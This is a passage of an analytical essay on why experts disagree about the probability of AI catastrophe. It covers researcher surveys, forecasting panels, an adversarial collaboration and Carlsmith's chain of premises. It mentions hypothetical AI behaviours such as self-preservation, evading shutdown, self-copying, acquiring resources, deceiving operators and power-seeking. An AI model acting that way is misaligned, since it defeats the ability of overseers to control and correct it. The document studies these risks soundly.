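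Other evidence suggests that researchers may have become more cautious. In 2023, about 35% of the authors who answered a question about the pace of AI said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The two figures don't measure a change of mind, because researchers can prefer slower progress without wanting someone to slow it down.

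### What researchers mention unprompted

O'Donovan and colleagues avoided leading questions by letting researchers name their own worries. They invited 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024, without offering payment. People started 7,595 surveys and finished 5,318, and the team analysed the 4,260 in which respondents had also ticked a consent box. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started, while Grace gives 4%, counting only the surveys analysed. Both rates are lower than the AI Impacts survey's.

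Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3.4% of those who answered named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. It presents this as a correction to media hype, and notes that extinction wasn't among the ten most common concerns.

The share who named existential risk depends partly on how the team sorted the answers into its 51 categories. The largest category, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%. "Alignment and control" (keeping AI systems in line with human values and under human control) and the loss of human agency were separate categories, with 4.0% and 1.0%. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, because one answer could belong to up to three categories. That is still a small minority, but it is not far below the share for malicious use.

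More importantly, the question is about priorities rather than probabilities. Somebody who thinks AI will almost certainly spread misinformation and has a 5% chance of destroying humanity might reasonably name either. Many respondents to the AI Impacts survey held mixed views of this kind. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. The two surveys are therefore compatible, since researchers can be hopeful about AI, worry mostly about its misuse, and still give a probability of extinction that would be alarming in other industries.

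The open-ended question is also biased, because people mention what is on their minds and few AI researchers think about human extinction in their daily work. The answers are good evidence of what concerns the field, but not of how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

### People who work on the risks

The summit's survey has the opposite problem, as its organisers acknowledged, because nearly everyone surveyed had already decided that existential risk deserved their attention. The results cover the 59 attendees who agreed to have their answers published. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, and had given them essays by its leading proponents to read before asking for their opinions. The critic guessed that those invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. One organiser accepted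 that the event selected for certain views, but thought that many attendees had completed the survey before reading the essays.

Despite this selection, the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. A government that trusted only AI safety leaders would still have to choose between very different estimates.

Some of the variation arose because respondents read the question differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they didn't think would necessarily make the future bad. Another didn't count it as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even after humans as they are today were gone. Two people could therefore expect the same future but give very different probabilities.

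Saeri and colleagues tried to reduce such misunderstandings with a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm over the next five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. They gave dangerous AI capabilities, a category that includes deception and weapons development, a 21.5% chance. With practical safety measures in place, they still put five risks above 10%.

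These figures look far more alarming than LEAP's. In LEAP's ninth survey, the median expert gave a 1% probability of AI catastrophe by 2030, even if AI progresses rapidly. But Saeri and colleagues count an event as catastrophic if, for example, it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to society. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than LEAP's threshold of 800 million deaths. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Even with slow AI progress, LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028. Total losses over five years would then pass $100 billion, although AI would be responsible for only some of them.

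Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the financial, physical and social thresholds on their scale may not be equally serious, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%. Their figures are means, not medians, and can't be added together because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon.

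### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP avoids some of these problems by asking several groups the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public, which the institute plans to run for three years. Because the panel stays broadly the same, a change in the median is more likely to mean that people have changed their minds than it would if each survey used a new sample.

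The institute recruits experts from several professions rather than from a single list of authors. At the launch, more than a third of them worked on AI policy and fewer than a quarter were computer scientists. If these professions disagree about the risk, the median expert's estimate depends on how many of each the institute recruited. The public group consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier studies, and the institute weights their answers to match the American population.

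LEAP has also had trouble with wording. An early question asked panel members what percentage of the panel would choose each of several descriptions of AI progress as the best match for the world in December 2030. The institute first reported the answers as the probabilities that the experts gave to each description, then corrected its report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected. A forecast of the panel's choices can differ from the forecaster's own probabilities. Someone who is 70% confident that progress will be slow, and who expects everyone to agree by 2030 on what happened, might give 100% as their best guess for the share of the panel that will choose the slow description. The ninth survey asked for probabilities of catastrophe directly, so it doesn't have this problem.

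That survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median estimates of AI catastrophe in each.

| AI catastrophe by | If progress up to 2030 is slow | If progress up to 2030 is rapid | Rapid divided by slow |
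|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The same people therefore gave estimates that differed at least fivefold when the institute changed only what it asked them to assume about the next few years. That is about the size of the gap between the two groups in the 2022 tournament, which used the same definition of catastrophe. LEAP's experts were close to the tournament's AI specialists (12%) when they assumed rapid progress, and close to its superforecasters (2.13%) when they assumed slow progress. The match may be a coincidence, and it doesn't prove that the two groups in 2022 disagreed because they expected different rates of progress. But anyone who quotes an expert estimate of the danger needs to know what the experts assumed about the technology.

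The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 from the same survey, without tying them to a scenario. Both fall between the slow and rapid estimates, closer to the slow. The institute has since begun collecting forecasts of catastrophic risks from a group of leading AI models, which gives policymakers another source of forecasts to choose from.

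The median expert also attributed a larger share of the total risk of global catastrophe to AI in the rapid world (about two-thirds) than in the slow world (roughly 30%). The experts' written reasons show that this share also depends on how one assigns causes. Some expected AI to be involved in almost any future catastrophe, including a war or a pandemic, while others treated those dangers as largely separate from AI and so gave it a smaller share.

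The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey gives only the experts' medians for catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters are still much less worried about deaths on that scale. For a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, the median probability was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. Panel members most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

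A superforecaster can be nearly certain that AI will cause a deadly accident and still doubt that it will ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some panel members said they held both views because they expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protective rules before anything could kill that many people.

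## Why do informed people disagree about the risk?

A government that has to choose between experts needs to know why they disagree, because some disagreements are easier to settle than others. If one side hasn't heard important facts or arguments, the government can bring the two sides together and ask them again afterwards. If the two sides expect different things from AI over the next few years, the government can wait and see who was right. But if they start from different assumptions about how the world works, there is no obvious expert to appeal to, because each side will judge the other's experts by its own assumptions.

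People who start with different assumptions can keep disagreeing even when they all respond to evidence correctly. Suppose one person thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1% and another thinks it is 25%. Both then learn something that is ten times as likely to be true if disaster is coming as if it isn't. By the rules of probability, the first person should move to about 1% and the second to about 77%, which leaves them about three times as far apart in percentage points as before.

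### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published an article on the study, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

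The study had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction caused by AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had argued their case well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and researchers with a more general focus who knew a lot about AI. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and expected each to give a figure above 10%. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the study is useful for what it found about their reasons, not for measuring how much experts in general disagree.

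Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than usual and included only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. It excluded a future in which AI took all power but left humanity comfortable.

The work lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views.

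| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics probably had little to do with the fall from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

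The gap also remained when the question allowed for survivors. For an event in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median estimates were 1% and 32%.

### Missing information

The organisers tested four explanations. The first was that the two sides had not engaged with each other's arguments. At the end, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Both groups described the sceptics' case in much the same way, saying that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for disaster are mostly theoretical. They also largely agreed on the concerned side's case, which included the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

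The sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out an important one, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed out that this argument came first on the concerned group's own list. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the first explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion, and "moderate" seems fairer.

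The sceptics had also sat through four months of argument in the tournament before this study began. Anyone those arguments had persuaded to raise their estimate above 1% would not have qualified as a sceptic. The study therefore shows that some well-informed people remain sceptical, but not how common such people are. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement, though nobody has tried it.

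Among AI researchers at large, many people don't know the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Of the 111 who took part, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it.)

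Field found that opinions fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The first cluster was less familiar with safety concepts. Among those who knew little about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 41% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the subject well or fairly well.

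Field suggests that some experts are calm because they haven't come across the arguments for concern. Worry could also lead to knowledge, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. A survey that measures both at the same time can't show which came first. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also fairly weak, at −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts, so a sceptic could argue that they are worried because they know less about machine learning.

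The sample makes the finding harder to interpret. Only 9.3% of respondents, about ten people, were AI safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported Field's research. These researchers know the concepts and also worry about the risk, so they may account for part of the correlation.

Within the survey, Field tested whether information changes minds by randomly giving each respondent one of four short passages, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and, as a comparison, a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed after any of them. But each passage took less than five minutes to read, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of years of study. The collaboration is better evidence, because its sceptics learned the arguments in detail and remained sceptical. Ignorance may explain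 why some AI researchers are calm, but it can't be the whole explanation.

### Events before 2030

Perhaps the two sides disagree because they expect different things in the near future. If so, their estimates will soon converge as they see what happens. To test this second explanation, the organisers and participants of the collaboration came up with about 250 cruxes, questions whose answers would substantially change someone's estimate of the risk. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

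The best crux for bringing people together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The organisers calculated how much the answer would narrow the gap between each possible pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The median pair were two people they called Blake and Yael.

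1. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, so they were 22.7 percentage points apart.
2. If METR found these abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, leaving them about 30.3 points apart.
3. If it didn't, Blake would stay just below 0.2% and Yael would drop to 19.4%, leaving them 19.2 points apart.
4. Blake thought there was a 15% chance that METR would find the abilities, and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance. The organisers combined these into a probability of about 22%.
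5. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point smaller than at the start.

Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, and by that measure the reduction is 1.2 points, or about 5% of the gap. Either way, the best available question would leave nearly all of the disagreement unresolved.

The two sides would mostly move in the same direction rather than meet in the middle, and the gap would shrink chiefly because Yael would become less worried if the dangerous abilities failed to appear. If METR found them, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave this finding only a 1% chance. The median concerned participant gave it 25%.

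Some often-debated questions were useless as cruxes. The median person on each side would not change their estimate after learning whether the US economy had grown by an average of 4% a year up to 2030, or whether the US government had required companies to test AI systems before deploying them.

The 5% figure is easy to overinterpret, however, because it applies to one question, and nobody asked participants what they would think if several surprising things happened together. Arithmetic also limits how much a sceptic can expect their estimate to change. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, because that possibility alone would justify an estimate above 0.1%.

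Participants may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two deadly AI accidents, the second larger than the first, would raise their estimate to 37%. When they spent about an hour on a longer version of the question, the median answer was 17%, lower than their original estimate. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but some then lowered their estimates because of political news during the study.

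### Longer horizons and broader harms

The sides came much closer together when the organisers asked about the distant future and about a wider range of harms from AI, including extinction, a halving of the human population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The smaller gap supports the third explanation, that the sides disagree about how AI will develop over the long run.

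| When one of these outcomes happens | Sceptics' median | Concerned participants' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(The separate periods don't add up to the totals because each figure is a median, and different people may be in the middle each time.)

Both changes to the question narrowed the gap between the two groups. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's median estimate was more than 150 times the sceptics'. When the lesser disasters were included, it was less than five times as high, and when the period was also extended to 1,000 years, it was only a third higher. The sceptics were more pessimistic about one outcome, giving a 4% chance that people misusing AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100, compared with 2% among the concerned.

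The two groups also agreed that powerful AI is likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of the areas that matter to the economy. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

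In follow-up interviews and written comments, sceptics gave reasons for the delay they expected. Even if AI could do most mental tasks, many important ones might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and robots might improve more slowly than software. Sceptics also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision.

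The two sides' agreement about the next 1,000 years may matter for policy. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same response as a 25% chance. But the agreement is weak evidence that the two sides are close to the truth, since nobody has shown any skill at forecasting that far ahead. A government deciding what to do this decade needs to know about the years before 2100, and the two sides still disagree about even the broad range of harms in that period.

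### Economic growth

Part of the difference lies in expectations about economic growth. In the 2022 tournament, the AI specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15%, several times its usual rate, in a single year before 2100. The superforecasters gave 2–3%.

The two groups were much closer on the technology itself. The specialists expected an AI system with a long list of advanced abilities by 2046, and the superforecasters by 2060. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said the growth question gets at a key mechanism behind the gap on risk. Someone who expects AI to become extremely capable, but thinks companies and governments will absorb it gradually and keep it under control, will expect neither explosive economic growth nor a sudden catastrophe.

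The participants in the collaboration were even further apart on economic growth. The concerned group's median probability of a year of 15% growth by 2070 was 43%, the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some argued that it would show people could control very powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was on the way.

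If the growth did happen, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 26% and the median sceptic at 0.5%. The two groups disagree about how quickly technology changes society, but knowing whether the growth will happen would leave most of the gap between their risk estimates in place.

More recent forecasts show that people can expect rapid AI progress without expecting extraordinary economic growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues in March 2026, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but US economic growth of only 2.5% a year, slightly above the usual official and private forecasts. These results don't settle the tournament's question, which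 was about one exceptional year at any time this century. But they suggest that if AI experts and superforecasters still disagree about growth, they disagree mainly about later decades or unlikely outcomes.

### Starting assumptions

The fourth explanation was that the two sides' worldviews differ in ways that go beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that events rarely follow anyone's theory. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones, as when humans reached most continents and large mammals died out. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that humans will survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

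A concerned participant, called Teshi by the organisers, thought the two sides disagreed because they started from different defaults. Sceptics list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list the things that would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose everyone agrees that four independent steps each have a 70% chance of going well. The probability of disaster is 0.8% if all four must go badly, but 76% if one failure is enough. The sceptics' summary of the other side's case left out this argument, so they may have understood the individual steps better than how the concerned participants combined them.

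The two sides also disagreed about whose opinions count as evidence. Of the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative to the sceptics was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would by then put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The most informative to the concerned group was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. One sceptic explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their views would not necessarily be a reason to change one's own.

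This is the study's most discouraging result for a government looking for an expert to settle the matter. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that participants probably meant that if people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds, there would be good evidence for doing so, not that they would simply copy their peers. But each side expected this mainly of its own people.

The fourth explanation is still the least well tested. It rests mostly on the organisers' observations of how people argued, and they did not measure anyone's views on other subjects. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that the concerned participants' fondness for long theoretical arguments is a general difference in outlook only if they reason this way about other questions too. If they do so only for AI, it may be special pleading. Another commenter thought the difference came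 from the positions themselves, because people who say the future will resemble the past can point to history, while people who predict a break with the past have little except theory to offer.

Karger has suggested asking both sides how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. If people who worry about AI think it came closer than the other side does, they may see the world as more fragile in general. In the tournament, people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for other dangers, which hints that they do.

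Differences in moral values seem a less likely explanation. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments that prominent AI optimists and pessimists made on a popular podcast, and found that the two groups disagreed mainly about causes and predictions. The analysis covers only the reasons people gave in public, which may not be their actual reasons. Still, the finding is consistent with the collaboration, in which many sceptics considered even their own low estimates worryingly high.

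### Remote feedback and motives

Karger and colleagues, who organised the tournament, offer a more psychological explanation. They argue that it would be puzzling for the debate to barely move either side if participants had weighed evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already think when no result will soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that strong believers in AI risk were extreme only in their long-range forecasts, and overestimated other people's.

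The first part of this evidence has an innocent explanation. Someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only after years of accelerating progress should make ordinary forecasts for the near future and alarming ones for later. Karger himself has said that the early part of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line. The overestimates of other people's views are harder to explain this way, but they could come from spending a lot of time with like-minded people rather than from bias in handling evidence.

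The theory also doesn't show which side is wrong. Feedback is just as remote for a superforecaster who says 0.38% as for a specialist who says 3%, and either could be looking for evidence that confirms their view. People often accuse AI safety researchers of having a motive to exaggerate, because their careers and status depend on the danger being real. But it is just as easy to accuse AI developers of playing down the danger to protect their profits, or superforecasters of clinging to the methods that made their reputations.

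A commenter on the collaboration argued that AI safety researchers have a stronger motive to hold their view than superforecasters do. On this view, the researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. This is a fair reason to examine the researchers' arguments more carefully, but it can't replace examining them, because people with a strong motive to believe something are sometimes right, and many of the researchers may have acquired the motive only after the arguments convinced them.

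## What kind of knowledge does the question call for?

Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe means combining judgements about technology, human behaviour, government and mass death. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers from AI, points out that there is no standard method. People use their own views of how fast AI will progress, how hard it is to control, how well governments will respond and what could go wrong. Hardly anyone knows all these subjects well, so it helps to split the estimate into parts and ask who knows most about each.

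### The chain of events

The table divides a catastrophe into four steps. The probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic, and each is the chance of that step happening if the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Illustrative probability by 2100 | Fields that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| People build very capable AI | 80% | Machine learning, computer engineering, economics |
| The AI pursues harmful ends, or people misuse it | 50% | AI safety research, criminology, security studies |
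| Safeguards and institutions fail to stop the harm | 25% | Computer security, safety engineering, law, political science |
| More than 10% of living people die within five years | 20% | Epidemiology, research on nuclear war and food supply |

No field covers the whole chain of events that could lead to an AI catastrophe. An epidemiologist, for instance, may not know whether an AI system would ever help to start an epidemic.

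Multiplying the four figures gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2%. If a specialist in regulation persuades everyone that safeguards would fail 75% of the time, the total rises to 6%. If an epidemiologist persuades them that the harm would reach catastrophic scale only 2% of the time, it falls to 0.2%. But a machine learning researcher who proves that very capable AI is certain to arrive raises the total only from 2% to 2.5%.

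The real debate may be similar. Both sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration thought very capable AI was likely by 2100. They probably disagreed more about the later steps, where knowing how AI systems work helps less. Modest differences in those steps multiply into a large difference in the total. Someone who accepts the 80% but halves each of the other three figures gets a total of 0.25%, one-eighth of the original. The two groups' medians for AI extinction in the 2022 tournament also differed by a factor of about eight.

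Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used a longer chain for one route to existential catastrophe. Its six premises are that by 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make plans and understand what they could gain from power.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
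4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do a great deal of damage, for example more than $1 trillion.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, and reached an overall estimate of about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised this to more than 10%. The premises draw on economics, machine learning and politics, and the last belongs to moral philosophy because it concerns what makes a future bad.

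Other writers choose different steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) presents Carlsmith's premises alongside its own list, which includes the condition that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training.

The choice of steps can distort the overall estimate. Many people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, so dividing a step into smaller ones tends to make the result too low. Someone who would give a step 50% might divide it into three parts and give each 60%, which multiplies to about 22%. A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes AI systems with harmful aims, deliberate misuse, failures inside organisations and reckless competition between developers. It also describes how humanity could permanently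 lose power by gradually becoming dependent on AI, without any initial disaster.

But they also insist that each step needs its own evidence. Proof that an AI system can deceive its operators doesn't show that governments would fail to respond. Anyone arguing that humanity would go extinct must also explain why people scattered across the world, in very different circumstances, would all fail to survive or adapt.

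Uncertainty about the individual steps matters too. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gave a best estimate of 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI and thought the true risk was more likely than not to be below 3%. To see how such a result can arise, suppose a chain has three steps, each equally likely to have a true probability of 1% or 50%. The average total probability is about 1.7%, but the total is 0.25% or less in seven of the eight possible combinations and 12.5% in the other. A specialist who could establish the true figure for one step would change the average to either 3.3% or 0.07%. A government that cares about expected deaths still needs the average, so it can't ignore the risk just because the risk is probably low.

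### Who is trespassing?

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) calls experts who pass judgement on matters outside their field "epistemic trespassers". One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Trespassing is less obvious with "hybridized" questions, which require evidence or skills from two or more fields. To explain the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, for example, researchers need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is also a hybridized question, so nearly everyone who confidently gives an overall estimate is judging some matters outside their field.

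Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer, and thinks they rarely succeed. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, as most people would say of astrology. A machine learning researcher who says this about AI safety research or political science would need to know that field well enough to judge it.

The trespasser might also say that evidence from their own field settles the question. This defence works better for low estimates than for high ones, because a chain of events can't be more probable than its least probable step. If an epidemiologist could show that even a determined and capable AI had only a 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, the total probability couldn't exceed 1%, whatever other fields found. Evidence about one step can't justify a high estimate, because every step has to be fairly likely. But a low figure for one step only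 limits the probability of routes that include that step. Even if machine learning researchers proved that AI systems will never have harmful aims of their own, people could still misuse them.

The last defence is that the trespasser's skills carry over to the new field. Philosophers and forecasters are the most likely to rely on it. Ballantyne reviews psychological research suggesting that skills often fail to transfer. Children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling food in the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school. In an older experiment, learning how water bends light did help boys adjust their aim when the depth of an underwater target changed, but the new task was very like the old one. Ballantyne concludes that people who claim to have transferred a skill should show a record of success in the new field. Even then, they would lack the field's evidence.

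A philosopher can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises and has some claim to expertise on the moral question in Carlsmith's chain, but philosophical training doesn't teach how often safeguards fail. Forecasters are used to combining evidence from subjects they don't know well, which is closer to what estimating the overall probability requires, though that skill may not extend to AI catastrophe. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think trespassers can defend themselves more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided they also have a good sense of how and to whom to defer. By this standard, a forecaster who takes the estimate for each step from people who study it is in a better position than a machine learning researcher who guesses three of the four. Watson (2022) is also more forgiving than Ballantyne and regards many crossings between fields as neighbourly.

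*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) applies Ballantyne's idea of epistemic trespassing to AI researchers who make claims about safety, and suggests that safety experts should evaluate those claims. This assumes that safety researchers are the relevant experts. The blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* describes the opposite danger, in which a group claims a subject as its own and its members vouch for one another without any objective test of who is right. Chemists can prove their expertise by producing results that others can reproduce. AI safety researchers can do the same when they change how a model behaves, but not when they estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

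Ballantyne advises experts to learn the other fields, work with people who know them, or answer confidently only the part of the question within their own field. He also lets experts make conditional claims, such as "if another field shows this, then that follows". This suits a chain of claims well, because an AI safety researcher can estimate how likely very capable AI is to pursue harmful ends if somebody builds it, without saying whether anyone will build it or how governments would react.

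Few studies have asked for estimates in this form. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI risk and economic growth, divided the total into four components but found no expert estimates of any of them, so it used rough guesses. Saeri and colleagues came closer by asking each expert to rate the severity of only the kinds of risk they knew about. But the experts themselves decided which kinds they knew about, and each rating still covered everything from cause to final harm.

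Recommendations about policy involve yet another kind of judgement. In *What Do Experts Know?*, Fileva gives the example of epidemiologists who recommended lockdowns in 2020. They were experts on infection, but not on the economic effects or on how to weigh one harm against another. A panel that recommends halting AI development also judges how much people should give up to reduce the danger, and expertise in AI doesn't settle that. Fileva accepts that partial expertise is sometimes the best available, especially in an emergency. The panel should still say which parts of its advice are outside its expertise.

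### Joining the field

The median risk estimate among AI safety researchers could be high because unworried people rarely join the field, or because researchers have discovered by studying the danger that it is real. To illustrate the first explanation, suppose that 50 students put the risk at 20% and 1,000 put it at 1%. If one in five of the worried students joins the field, and one in 200 of the others, the field gains ten worried people and five unworried ones. The median estimate among these new members is 20%, although the median among all the students is 1%.

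Social pressure may also influence estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the AI safety community as an echo chamber in which people signal commitment to the cause by giving high estimates. They suspect similar biases among AI researchers, many of whom entered the field because they believe AI can change the world, and among forecasters, whose community overlaps with effective altruism.

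Working in a field can also teach people not to worry. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an AI researcher recalls knowing the arguments for concern before the deep-learning boom of 2012 but assuming that others in the field had good reasons to reject them. After ten years in the field, the researcher thought they rejected the arguments mainly for cultural and historical reasons. This is only one person's account, but it describes a bias that Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight.

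Better evidence would come from questioning people before they join the field. A fellowship in AI safety could record every applicant's estimate, choose among the qualified applicants by lottery, and question the winners and losers again a few years later. If applicants already gave higher figures than other students, that would be a selection effect. A difference that appeared later between winners and losers would be an effect of joining the field. Researchers could then check whether the people who became more worried also became better at predicting the results of safety experiments, which would suggest that they had learned something and not only adopted their colleagues' opinions. The study should also follow people who leave, because a field becomes more worried on average if those who stop worrying go elsewhere.

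*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used this method on a small scale, surveying the audience before and after the event. The event can't have caused the high estimates people arrived with. Self-selection can't explain all of the difference from AI researchers either, because the audience was surveyed more than two years after the researchers, with a slightly different question and ranges for answers. Some of the audience may also have become worried by reading about AI long before they came.

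### Whether anyone is an expert

It may be that nobody is an expert on AI catastrophe as a whole. That depends partly on what an expert is. Grundmann compares several definitions:

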